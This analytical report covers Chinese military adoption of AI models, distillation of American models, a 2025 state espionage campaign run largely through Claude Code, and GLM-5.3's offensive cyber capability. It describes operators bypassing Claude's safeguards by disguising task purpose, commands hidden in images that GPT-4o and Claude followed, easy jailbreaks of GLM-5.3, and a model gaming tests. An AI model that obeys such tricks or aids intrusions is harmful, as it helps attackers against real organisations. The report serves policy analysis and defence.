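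Two studies published in October 2025 give smaller numbers. Cheung and Lau, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, found dozens of separate documents over six months containing requests for tools based on DeepSeek's models. A Reuters review of hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Qwen. The PLA's procurement website publishes around 25,000 notices a day, so these are a tiny share of its purchases. That share understates how many units use DeepSeek, because a unit with suitable computers can download it for free without issuing a notice.

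McFaul and Bresnick report that in August 2025 a PLA unit requested a DeepSeek-based system to translate, answer questions, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for DeepSeek in a system for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles, and a third was for its use in propaganda and "psychological attack". Reuters found two dozen tenders and patents on drones that recognise targets or move in formation with little human help, though not all involved language models. Beihang University, which specialises in aviation, applied for a patent on using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to deal with small, slow aircraft.

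Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said in May 2025 that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take a conventional planning team 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and the figures themselves give reason to doubt it. The human team would have had about 17 seconds for each scenario, which is far too little to plan a battle. The system would have had about 5 milliseconds for each, so either many chips worked in parallel or ordinary simulation software did most of the calculation. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how much faster a real headquarters would become.

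Cheung and Lau found that private companies won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which sells computers with Huawei processors and is eligible for classified projects. Its defence contracts, worth tens of millions of yuan, are all for AI hardware. Since the model itself is free, much of the money evidently goes on machines that can run it inside a military network. (Some PLA documents ask for American Nvidia chips instead.)

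This pattern differs from the PLA's AI purchases as a whole. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, which is based on award notices from 2023 and 2024, found that state-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing ties to the PLA still led. Cheung and Lau suggest that private companies react faster to new technology. A new model also gives newcomers a chance because installing a downloaded model on a server requires none of the weapons experience that protects the older suppliers.

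### The records in the House report

The most recent documents come from the joint report of the two US House committees, which their Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published on 20 November 2026. Its main subject, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), was the use of Chinese open-weight models by American companies. The records on the PLA, as IANS describes them, cover almost two years:

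- In October 2024 the PLA wanted Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network, where staff could adapt them for local use.
- In January 2026 it wanted servers for an "intelligent command information system" on which developers could work with Qwen as well as DeepSeek.
- In May 2026 it asked for comments on a project to develop software and AI agents with DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and models from MiniMax on a closed network.
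- On 2 July 2026 it sought DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records, check them and assist with clinical decisions.
- On 10 July 2026 it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range.

The October 2024 notice is further evidence that the PLA was seeking domestic models before R1. The later notices show that the PLA hasn't committed to DeepSeek. Reuters had found only one tender naming Qwen in 2025, but three of the four notices from 2026 allow it. Asking for several model families at once protects a unit from relying on the wrong company and lets it switch when a better model appears. It also makes adoption harder to date. The cyber-range notice came less than three months after DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 but almost eighteen months after R1, so the lag depends on which model the unit had in mind.

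The committees also reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's headquarters in Beijing several times, most recently in August 2026. The bureau's work is understood to include signals intelligence and cyber espionage. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. In American intelligence reports, that phrase usually means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated enough for a firmer judgement. The committees did not say what the visitors discussed. The visitors could have been buying a product, asking for technical help or attending a demonstration.

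The visits matter because anyone can download GLM without going to Zhipu. A procurement notice for an open-weight model shows the PLA wants it, but not that the developer is helping. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models and told the investigators it had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer. A PLA unit could use Qwen in the same way. Regular meetings between a developer and a cyber-espionage unit would suggest a closer relationship, and perhaps earlier access to new models.

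The chairmen want the US government to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, and their foreword for the House Homeland Security Committee compares the models to Huawei's network equipment. Evidence of military use supports their case, so they had reason to select the most alarming notices. But the procurement records are the PLA's own documents, and McFaul and Bresnick independently found a similar request for a cyber range. The committees are the only source for the account of the visits, although a classified annex may contain more.

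### Doubts inside the PLA

Supporters of DeepSeek in the PLA stress its low cost and its independence from foreign suppliers. NUDT researchers cited by Cheung and Lau claim that it takes about 40% less energy to train than systems like GPT-4, and that it suits electronic warfare because it can combine information from radar, satellites and drones. In May 2025 a senior engineer at AVIC's Shenyang institute, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said his team was already using DeepSeek.

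Some objections concern the information available to a language model. An August 2024 article in *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of China's Central Military Commission, compared large models to encyclopedias that contain only their training data and so need fresh intelligence to judge a battlefield. An operator can supply new reports with each question, but the answers are then only as good as those reports. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science had warned earlier that the PLA lacked suitable material for training intelligence models, partly because state secrets are hard to use in training. A model trained on secrets may reveal them to anyone who can question it. In February 2024, other researchers at the academy wrote that the limits of such systems could have catastrophic consequences in command and control.

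Open weights also create risks. Some Chinese analysts fear manipulation by an adversary, exposed code and leaked data. Running the model on a closed network reduces the risk of leaks, but an adversary can still download the same weights and search at leisure for inputs that make the model fail. An attack that works on the original model may still work on a fine-tuned version. DeepSeek's supporters propose addressing these concerns with verification, watermarks that help trace leaks, and stricter login checks.

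There is also disagreement about whether DeepSeek's models can run on drones. One paper argued that DeepSeek was small enough, at about an eighth of GPT-4's size. Experts at the PLA's artillery and air-defence academy replied in effect that R1 was far too large for small vehicles, and they are right. R1 has 671 billion parameters. Even at one byte each, storing them takes 671 gigabytes, or nine 80-gigabyte chips. The academy's experts preferred V3 because they considered it more compact, but it is the same size as R1. They may have meant one of the much smaller models that DeepSeek or other developers derived from the large ones. In that case, test results for the full R1 are a poor guide to how the model on a drone would perform.

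The most persistent objection is about responsibility. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles for phrases that place the final decision with a human commander. Articles containing them rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, somewhat faster than articles about AI, which rose from 967 to 2,513. Lim treats these counts as evidence of an institutional commitment to human command, though they measure how often the newspaper repeats a position, not what officers believe or what a unit would do in combat. Such a commitment would allow a model to sort reports and draft options, but it gives cautious officers an argument against delegating more.

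Most of these objections matter little for a system that translates documents or drafts medical records. This helps explain why the clearest reports of use are about hospitals and offices, while the command and drone systems are still only requests.

### How far the documents go

The table measures each step from the release of the model concerned. For steps that involve DeepSeek, it counts from R1.

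| Step | Date | Time since release | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT, from Llama | June 2024 | 16 months | research paper |
| Radar jamming with Llama 2 | October 2024 | 15 months | research paper, simulation only |
| First procurement document naming DeepSeek | February 2025 | under 6 weeks | procurement document |
| P60 vehicle with DeepSeek | February 2025 | about 1 month | exhibition and supplier's claim |
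| TRS model for simulating wars | March 2025 | 7 weeks | supplier's claim |
| Treatment advice in a PLA hospital | March 2025 | 2 months | user's announcement |
| Research at an aircraft design institute | May 2025 | over 3 months | user's statement |
| Translation and flight-path analysis | August 2025 | 7 months | procurement notice |
| Servers for a command system | January 2026 | 12 months | procurement notice |
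| Cyber range | July 2026 | almost 18 months | procurement notice |

The dates of the two Llama projects can't be compared directly with those of the DeepSeek projects, because a journal paper takes months to publish and a notice takes only days. That difference accounts for part of the apparent acceleration between 2024 and 2025, but the rest is probably real. A Chinese model needs less work to handle Chinese text and raises fewer political doubts, and many state bodies were adopting DeepSeek at the same time. By 2025 the PLA's suppliers also had two years of experience with language models.

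Only the hospital and the aircraft designers gave evidence of their own use, and the designers work for a state company rather than the PLA. The vehicle shows that a supplier could put DeepSeek into military equipment, or at least advertise that it had. Reuters could not establish whether all the products in its documents existed. Recorded Future found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in procurement records, but identified only three likely purchases or attempted purchases for intelligence work and another fifteen that were plausible but unconfirmed.

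The unit that sought servers for a command system in January 2026 had probably not finished it, so the delay between R1's release and fielding was more than a year. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA favours prototypes and rapid purchasing, so some systems could move quickly from notice to trial, but many will never get beyond a trial.

The evidence suggests that the Chinese military takes about two months to start using a newly released open-weight model for simple office and medical tasks. There is also evidence of serious interest in using these models for command, cyber operations and drones, but no date of first use.

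### What American release decisions can still affect

Meta's decision to publish Llama in 2023 gave Chinese military researchers a better starting point than they would otherwise have had. Publishing the best American open-weight model for a task helps the PLA only to the extent that it outperforms the best Chinese one, and not at all if the Chinese model is better. Some Chinese models were already available when the ChatBIT team was working, so even then the gain was smaller than if Llama had been the only model available.

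C has since risen a great deal. Luong (2026) reports in *Two Loops* that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights, and that developers had produced more than 100,000 variants of Qwen by March 2026, making it the largest model family on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Most of the leading open-weight models are now Chinese, so an American company that withholds its weights denies the PLA very little. The PLA would also accept some loss of quality to avoid depending on a foreign supplier. Reuters links DeepSeek's popularity with the PLA to what Beijing calls "algorithmic sovereignty".

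An American open-weight model could still help if it were the best for a particular size of computer, such as one with a single chip. Chinese developers can also build on American weights, as DeepSeek did with Llama 3.3, and pass the resulting models to military users under a Chinese name. A licence doesn't prevent this indirect use, just as Llama's licence didn't prevent ChatBIT.

Withholding weights has also become riskier for the United States, because American companies that want a cheap model to run themselves may then choose a Chinese one. In 2024, critics of open release cited ChatBIT as a warning. The first group of recommendations in the 2026 House report is "Build the American Alternative", because the committees found that the United States lacked a competitive open-weight model at the price the market demanded.

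Decisions about proprietary models still matter more than decisions about open-weight ones. As long as the best American systems remain ahead of every Chinese model, the PLA can't match them by downloading DeepSeek or Qwen. It has to use the American systems through accounts, distill them, or wait.

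## American proprietary models used by Chinese military researchers and state hackers

The fastest way to use a new American model is to open an account, and state hackers have done so. By mid-September 2025, a group that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese state was using Claude to break into real networks, less than seven months after Anthropic released the first version of the tool the group used. Chinese military researchers have used distillation, which is slower. Their papers appeared roughly one to three years after the American models they used, and none documents a distilled model in operational use.

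### How distillation works

Engineers choose a skill, such as writing code, and prepare thousands of questions that require it. They put the questions to the stronger model, called the teacher, save its answers, and discard or correct the bad ones. They then use the resulting answers to train a weaker model, called the student, which runs on their own computers and no longer needs the teacher.

When researchers train one model on another's answers, sorting those answers can take much of the effort. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes a project by Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, in which researchers had OpenAI's InstructGPT produce eight answers to each question and corrected the weaker ones by hand. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026),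 a civilian team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. The team used these examples to train Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B.

During training, the student predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time, and the software adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss

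L = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Here x is the question, yₜ is token number t of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student gave that token. A token the student gave a 10% probability adds 2.3 to the loss, while one it gave 90% adds only 0.1. Training therefore changes the student most where it would have answered differently from the teacher.

Google researchers first developed the technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). In that version, the student model copies the probabilities that the teacher model gives to all the possible answers. A customer usually sees only the finished text, which contains less information, so the engineers have to ask more questions to teach the student model the same skill.

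The finished text also leaves out how the teacher reached its answer. A student trained on the intermediate steps can learn to work through similar problems itself, so records of a model's reasoning are especially valuable to competitors. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek of prompting Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind completed answers. Anthropic also found DeepSeek using Claude as a grader. A teacher used this way scores the student's attempts at a task, and training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

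### What the student gains and lacks

A small model trained on a larger model's outputs can come close to the larger one on a narrow task, and it costs much less to run. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941 reported that their small model's summaries of software code did not differ significantly from GPT-3.5's in accuracy, completeness or concision. That doesn't mean the small model could do the many other things GPT-3.5 could.

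Unlike stealing a model's weights, distillation doesn't give a developer the whole model. Toner, who heads CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told the Senate committee that it lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of training. The developer still needs a capable base model, chips and a way to train the skills that the collected answers don't cover. The student model may also repeat the teacher model's mistakes, and it knows little about subjects missing from both its original training and the answers.

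The student model may also lack the teacher model's safeguards. It learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training includes such refusals, and its developer has no obligation to include them.

### Authorised and unauthorised use

Most distillation is ordinary engineering. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones, and academics often distill commercial models for research. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* distinguishes acceptable from disputed distillation mainly by whether it is authorised. In the disputed cases, a developer uses deception or gets round access controls to copy a competitor's capabilities.

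OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' answers to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms require permission to do so. Breaking those terms is a breach of contract, which isn't necessarily a crime. Cheung cites a legal scholar at Xiangtan University who considers the clauses practically unenforceable because copyright protects expression, whereas distillation copies a model's abilities. The scholar proposes that China let its developers distill foreign models for a set fee, even if the foreign companies object.

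### Military research with American models

Reuters examined more than 80 papers and patents for its July 2026 investigation of military distillation, and Cheung's study for the Jamestown Foundation, published the same month, covers dozens of papers. The table lists the cases in which researchers used an identifiable American model and includes the civilian project from Shanghai for comparison.

| Researchers | American model | Model released | Paper | Interval | Purpose |
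|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xidian University and a People's Armed Police laboratory | InstructGPT | January 2022 | 2024 | over 2 years | train a smaller model |
| PLA Unit 96941 | GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2025 | over 2 years | summarise code on a closed network |
| North University of China | Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 2025 | about a year | classify text |
| Nanjing University of Science and Technology | GPT-4o and two Claude models | May 2024 (GPT-4o) | 2025 | up to 19 months | test attacks on the models |
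| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | o1 | September 2024 | November 2024 | 2 months | train Qwen to reason |

The intervals overstate how long the military researchers waited to use new models. According to Cheung, Chinese academic and military journals take one to two years to publish, so papers from 2025 mostly describe experiments on models from 2023 and 2024. If that is right, Unit 96941 may have started work within a year or so of GPT-3.5's release. The Shanghai team's paper appeared quickly because the team posted it without waiting for a journal.

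None of the military teams distilled a model that was at the frontier when its paper came out. GPT-3.5 was one of the best models available until GPT-4 replaced it in March 2023. Claude 3 Haiku was never at the frontier, because it was the smallest and cheapest model in its family. Researchers at North University of China, which has roots in the weapons industry but isn't part of the PLA, used Haiku to build a surveillance tool, a classifier they proposed for monitoring social media and moderating content.

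Unit 96941's work is the clearest case of a military unit turning an American proprietary model into something it can use on a closed network. Reuters links the unit to intelligence and cyber warfare, while Cheung suggests it may belong to the PLA Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, because Rocket Force unit numbers begin with 96. Both could be correct. Summarising code helps programmers understand unfamiliar software, which could help with routine maintenance or with finding flaws in an enemy's systems.

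The drone studies in the Reuters review, and the Academy of Military Sciences' simulated target recognition at sea, appear to use distillation in its original sense, in which engineers train a small image-recognition network to imitate one too large for the hardware. This compression may well make Chinese weapons more useful, but it requires no American frontier model, so it is not evidence of how quickly American capabilities spread. Cheung found that most public-security projects likewise distill Chinese models. One team at a state electronics company, for example, shrank a model to fit inside street cameras.

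Several other papers concern attacks on models. The Nanjing team hid written commands in pictures of tanks and warships and reported that GPT-4o and Claude followed them. The experiment tested whether an enemy could mislead a model that interprets battlefield images, and involved no copying. Another group, from two PLA universities and an undisclosed unit, used distillation to build a stand-in for a closed model, then searched for inputs that fooled it. Cheung treats this as preparation for unauthorised distillation, but researchers commonly build stand-ins only to test a system's weaknesses.

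Cheung's evidence of concealment is also uneven. Researchers from the PLA Cyberspace Force and a PLA university studied how to remove watermarks, the hidden patterns that can show where a model came from, while keeping the model's abilities, which is directly relevant to hiding a copied model. Cheung presents a second paper as an attempt to conceal a model's origins, but its title is about backdoors in federated learning, a method by which several parties train one model together. Hiding a backdoor from the other parties is a different aim from hiding that a model was trained on an American model's outputs.

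### The accusations against Chinese developers

The PLA gets most of its language models from Chinese companies, so those companies' distillation of American models could affect it more than its own small projects do. SCSP, an American think tank, finds documented state use of models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, but only indirect ties between the state and MiniMax or Moonshot.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic watched MiniMax's campaign while it was running and saw the company redirect nearly half its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. A company that already has accounts and a collection system can therefore begin extracting a new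 capability within a day of release, though it must still train and release its own model before anyone else benefits.

Euronext reported that Anthropic, in a letter to two senators dated 10 June, attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba, who used almost 25,000 accounts. By September, Anthropic had raised its count to more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, according to ThePrint. The two periods overlap, so adding the totals would count some exchanges twice, but the daily average rose from about 640,000 to about 1.6 million.

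*Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot in September, and that OpenAI accused users connected with Moonshot of trying to extract its models' reasoning. Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had sent their own customers' live conversations through Claude and trained on its replies. If so, the companies obtained realistic questions at no extra cost, and some customers' sensitive information went to an American company without their knowledge.

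SCSP warns that the counts are allegations by the providers that nobody has independently verified. The counts are also a crude measure of what a student model could learn, because an exchange can be a few words or a long programming session. If exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, a figure assumed here for illustration, 28.8 million of them would yield about 58 billion tokens. That is well under 1% of the many trillions of words in a frontier model's training data, but 28.8 million exchanges is nearly 2,700 times the number of examples the Shanghai team used to improve Qwen.

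The US government has backed the companies. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" in a memo to federal agencies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In their joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of what they were doing, as Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported. That is a weaker charge than saying the government directed them. Reuters reviewed more than 300 documents, in a report carried by AsiaOne, and found Chinese government documents that encourage distillation in general but none that tells companies to distill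 American models.

China's embassy called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. When American officials raised the matter in private talks in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Outsiders can't easily check Moonshot's denial over Kimi K3. Even if the company collected the 23 million exchanges, that wouldn't show how many it used to train Kimi K3 or how much they improved the model.

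### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for China's progress towards the American frontier. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the primary cause. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee found in November that "much of" China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models.

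Some of the evidence that Chinese developers distilled American models is weak. Researchers led by a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences got Alibaba's Qwen-Max to identify itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 to name OpenAI as its creator. Those answers are consistent with deliberate distillation, but a model can also learn them from web pages where people have posted chatbot conversations.

Better evidence came when American companies made distillation harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites two people who said that Z.ai had missed its target of releasing GLM-5.5 in November. One of them partly blamed better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai had still hoped to finish by the end of the year, which suggests that the safeguards had delayed the model by weeks rather than many months. The same person feared that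 new American limits on renting computing power abroad would delay it further, into 2027.

Moonshot's response also suggests that distillation matters to it. A person familiar with the company said that safeguards had slowed its work and that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. Moonshot did not immediately comment. If the account is accurate, protecting only OpenAI's and Anthropic's models makes copying harder but does not stop it, because a developer needs only one good enough model to distill from.

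### The espionage campaign of 2025

Hackers who use a model through an account don't need to distill it. They also have less need than an intelligence unit to run it on a closed network, because their targets are outside that network and they don't have to give the model their own side's secrets. But they risk exposing their operation to the provider.

Anthropic described such a case in November 2025, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It detected the activity in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude run programs and carry out long tasks, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic investigated for ten days, closing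 accounts as it found them and warning the organisations affected.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The human operators picked the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. In between, Claude surveyed networks, looked for weaknesses, tried to exploit them, collected login details and sorted stolen data. The operators got round its safeguards by misrepresenting the purpose of the work and hiding how the tasks fitted together. At peak activity, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than any human team could work.

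Claude sometimes invented login details that didn't work, or claimed to have found secret information that was actually public. The operators therefore had to check its results, which reduced the time they saved.

Outside security researchers doubted parts of the account. Anthropic published none of the technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that would let other defenders confirm the campaign or look for it on their own networks. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, criticised this and noted that the techniques were familiar. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, doubted that the attackers could get so much more out of the model than everyone else. Anthropic also corrected the first version of its account, which had put the request rate at thousands per second.

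There is stronger evidence that the campaign happened than that Claude did as much of the work as reported. Anthropic could read the requests on its own servers, but it didn't explain how it calculated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. If it counted actions, thousands of routine scans would outweigh a few human decisions that the outcome depended on. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its models are powerful and its monitoring works. Still, by July 2026 the leading American models had come close to completing the 32-step simulated network attack, so a high degree of autonomy is plausible, although those models were newer than the one the hackers had.

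Claude Code was released as a preview in February 2025, so the hackers adopted it in under seven months. If they were using the Claude 4 models, released that May, they adopted those in under four. Both figures are upper limits because Anthropic may not have noticed the first use. This is the best-documented operational use of an American frontier model by a group linked to the Chinese state. It isn't clear whether the group belonged to the PLA, because China's civilian intelligence service also sponsors hackers.

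Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes similar operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations and surveillance. One involved a group whose methods resembled those of the Russian hacking group Midnight Blizzard. ThePrint says the group ran phishing attacks and hijacked hotel Wi-Fi.

### Government measures in 2026

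American policy has so far consisted mostly of warnings and technical help. In the April memo, the government promised to share information with AI companies, and the September advisory gave them ways to detect extraction. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that existing export controls didn't cover unauthorised distillation at scale, because the developer doing the distilling receives text instead of chips or weights.

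*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation. The list restricts exports to named organisations, and Zhipu (Z.ai) was already on it. In November the two House committees recommended penalties for illicit extraction, but these won't take effect unless Congress or the administration acts. The Commerce Department's rule on overseas computing, in force since 19 November, affects the same companies but restricts their access to chips.

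### What access controls have achieved

Regional blocking has worked poorly. Anthropic refuses to sell in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, yet resellers offer Claude openly. ASIS International quotes a committee report that found Claude subscriptions and resold accounts on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The leading listings showed 50,000 transactions at a fraction of the official price. The report also listed Alibaba, Tencent and Tsinghua University among the customers of larger relay services. A state hacking group or a well-funded laboratory can easily afford to get around the block.

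Identity checks have made access harder but haven't stopped it. Anthropic tightened verification for students, security researchers and start-ups, the routes most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. But one relay service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed distillation with ordinary customers' requests and replaced any account that Anthropic closed. The later figures for Alibaba suggest that a campaign can use fewer accounts if it uses each one more heavily, and stricter checks on new accounts do little against accounts that are already open. At the campaign's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, more than 3,500 accounts averaged up to 850 exchanges each, compared with about 26 a day in the spring.

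Monitoring has achieved more. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's requests to individual researchers, caught MiniMax before it released the model it was training, and ended the 2025 espionage campaign. In each case, though, the users obtained something before Anthropic stopped them. In October 2026 Anthropic limited the editing of earlier parts of a conversation, to make its models' reasoning harder to extract. According to anonymous sources, Z.ai and Moonshot ran into trouble the following month, which is the first sign that such measures delay Chinese developers.

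Toner describes American companies' record of preventing misuse as mixed and points out that stricter filters would also block some legitimate customers. Security researchers are especially likely to be blocked, since their requests can look like an attacker's.

A hacker who loses a Claude account can now switch to an open-weight model that no provider monitors. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House committees, the attacker used a Chinese network-security testing program running on a DeepSeek model.

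## Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3: a restricted capability matched within months

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at attacking software, only to selected defenders, to keep the new capability away from attackers. Less than five months later anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model that did almost as well in Anthropic's own test. By then the defenders had found thousands of real flaws, but Anthropic's public register listed only 202 as fixed.

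### From April to September 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and withheld it from commercial release, according to Chmura's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026). The company describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make the program do what an attacker wants. About 50 organisations got the model at first, through Project Glasswing, and used it to search their own software for flaws. By early June they had found more than 10,000 flaws, according to Davison's *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026).

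Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 129 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and released the weights around the end of the month, some twenty weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Until then, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far. Anthropic published its own comparison on 29 September.

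Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, which it had released 59 days earlier, on a larger and more varied set of practice tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The model attempted each task in a simulated workspace, and a second AI system graded the attempts. Z.ai's staff couldn't build enough workspaces, so they had AI agents build more. The company wanted to make the model better at finding flaws, but the training also made it much better at exploiting them. Its score on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's software, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Z.ai has not disclosed the training data, so outsiders can't tell whether answers from American models contributed. Either way, a developer with a good base model can make a large advance in this field in about two months.

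### Anthropic's comparison

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared the two models for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, counting the attempts in which each model produced a working attack on a software flaw. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%).

That difference is too small to show which model is better. With n attempts each and success rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

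√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ),

which comes to 2.3 percentage points here. The measured difference is 1.5 points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 points in GLM-5.3's favour to 6 points in Mythos Preview's. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. Repeated attempts at the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

The result covers one part of a cyber operation. Neither rate measures how well a model chooses targets, moves through a network or avoids defenders. An attacker can also run the model repeatedly, which reduces the handicap of succeeding in only one attempt out of eight.

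The researchers also found in simulated tests that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This difference matters less than it seems for a downloaded model, since users can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning.

Anthropic has an interest in these findings because it competes with Z.ai and because they support its decision to restrict Mythos Preview, by showing that the feared capability spread without safeguards. But a company gains little commercially from announcing that a free model nearly equals one it had thought too dangerous to sell. Few outsiders can check the full comparison, because although GLM-5.3 is open to anyone, access to Mythos Preview is restricted.

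Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, its restricted model from April, which was no longer its best. GLM-5.3 had caught up with that model but still trailed the newer Claude Mythos 5. In Z.ai's own tests, Claude Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%.

### Why the estimates range from four to seven months

CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed the leading American systems by around four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Four months before GLM-5.3's announcement was mid-April, a week after Mythos Preview appeared, so CAISI's estimate is close to Anthropic's. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag of six to seven months, based on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability.

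Part of that disagreement may come from the choice of date to count back from. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model matched the top proprietary models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from late October gives March or April, which is again around the time of Mythos Preview. Counting back from GLM-5.3's announcement gives January or February, in which case the two evaluators do disagree.

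The company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on a different skill. In thirteen scenarios based on real incidents, the model had to plan an attack on a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on one another, and recover when something failed. GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, adds that Irregular had seen the same progression in proprietary models from GPT-5.2 onwards. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3 came out.

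| Tester | Skill | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (CyberGym) | finding and confirming known flaws | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Z.ai (ExploitBench) | progress towards a working exploit | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Anthropic | complete working exploits | 50 of 410 | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Irregular | attacks in many stages | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, different scenarios |
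| CAISI | cyber ability overall | about 4 months behind | leading American models |
| Epoch AI | cyber ability overall | 6 to 7 months behind | leading proprietary models |

GLM-5.3 does best at finding flaws and worst at long attacks, so the measured lag depends on an evaluator's mix of tasks. The apparent lead on CyberGym means little, because the test has become too easy to separate the best models. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) notes that CyberGym scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

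Scoring rules also affect the results. Irregular counts scenarios completed "at least once", which favors a model that succeeds only occasionally. A model with a 10% chance of completing a scenario on each attempt would have a 65% chance of completing it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, while Anthropic counted finished attacks.

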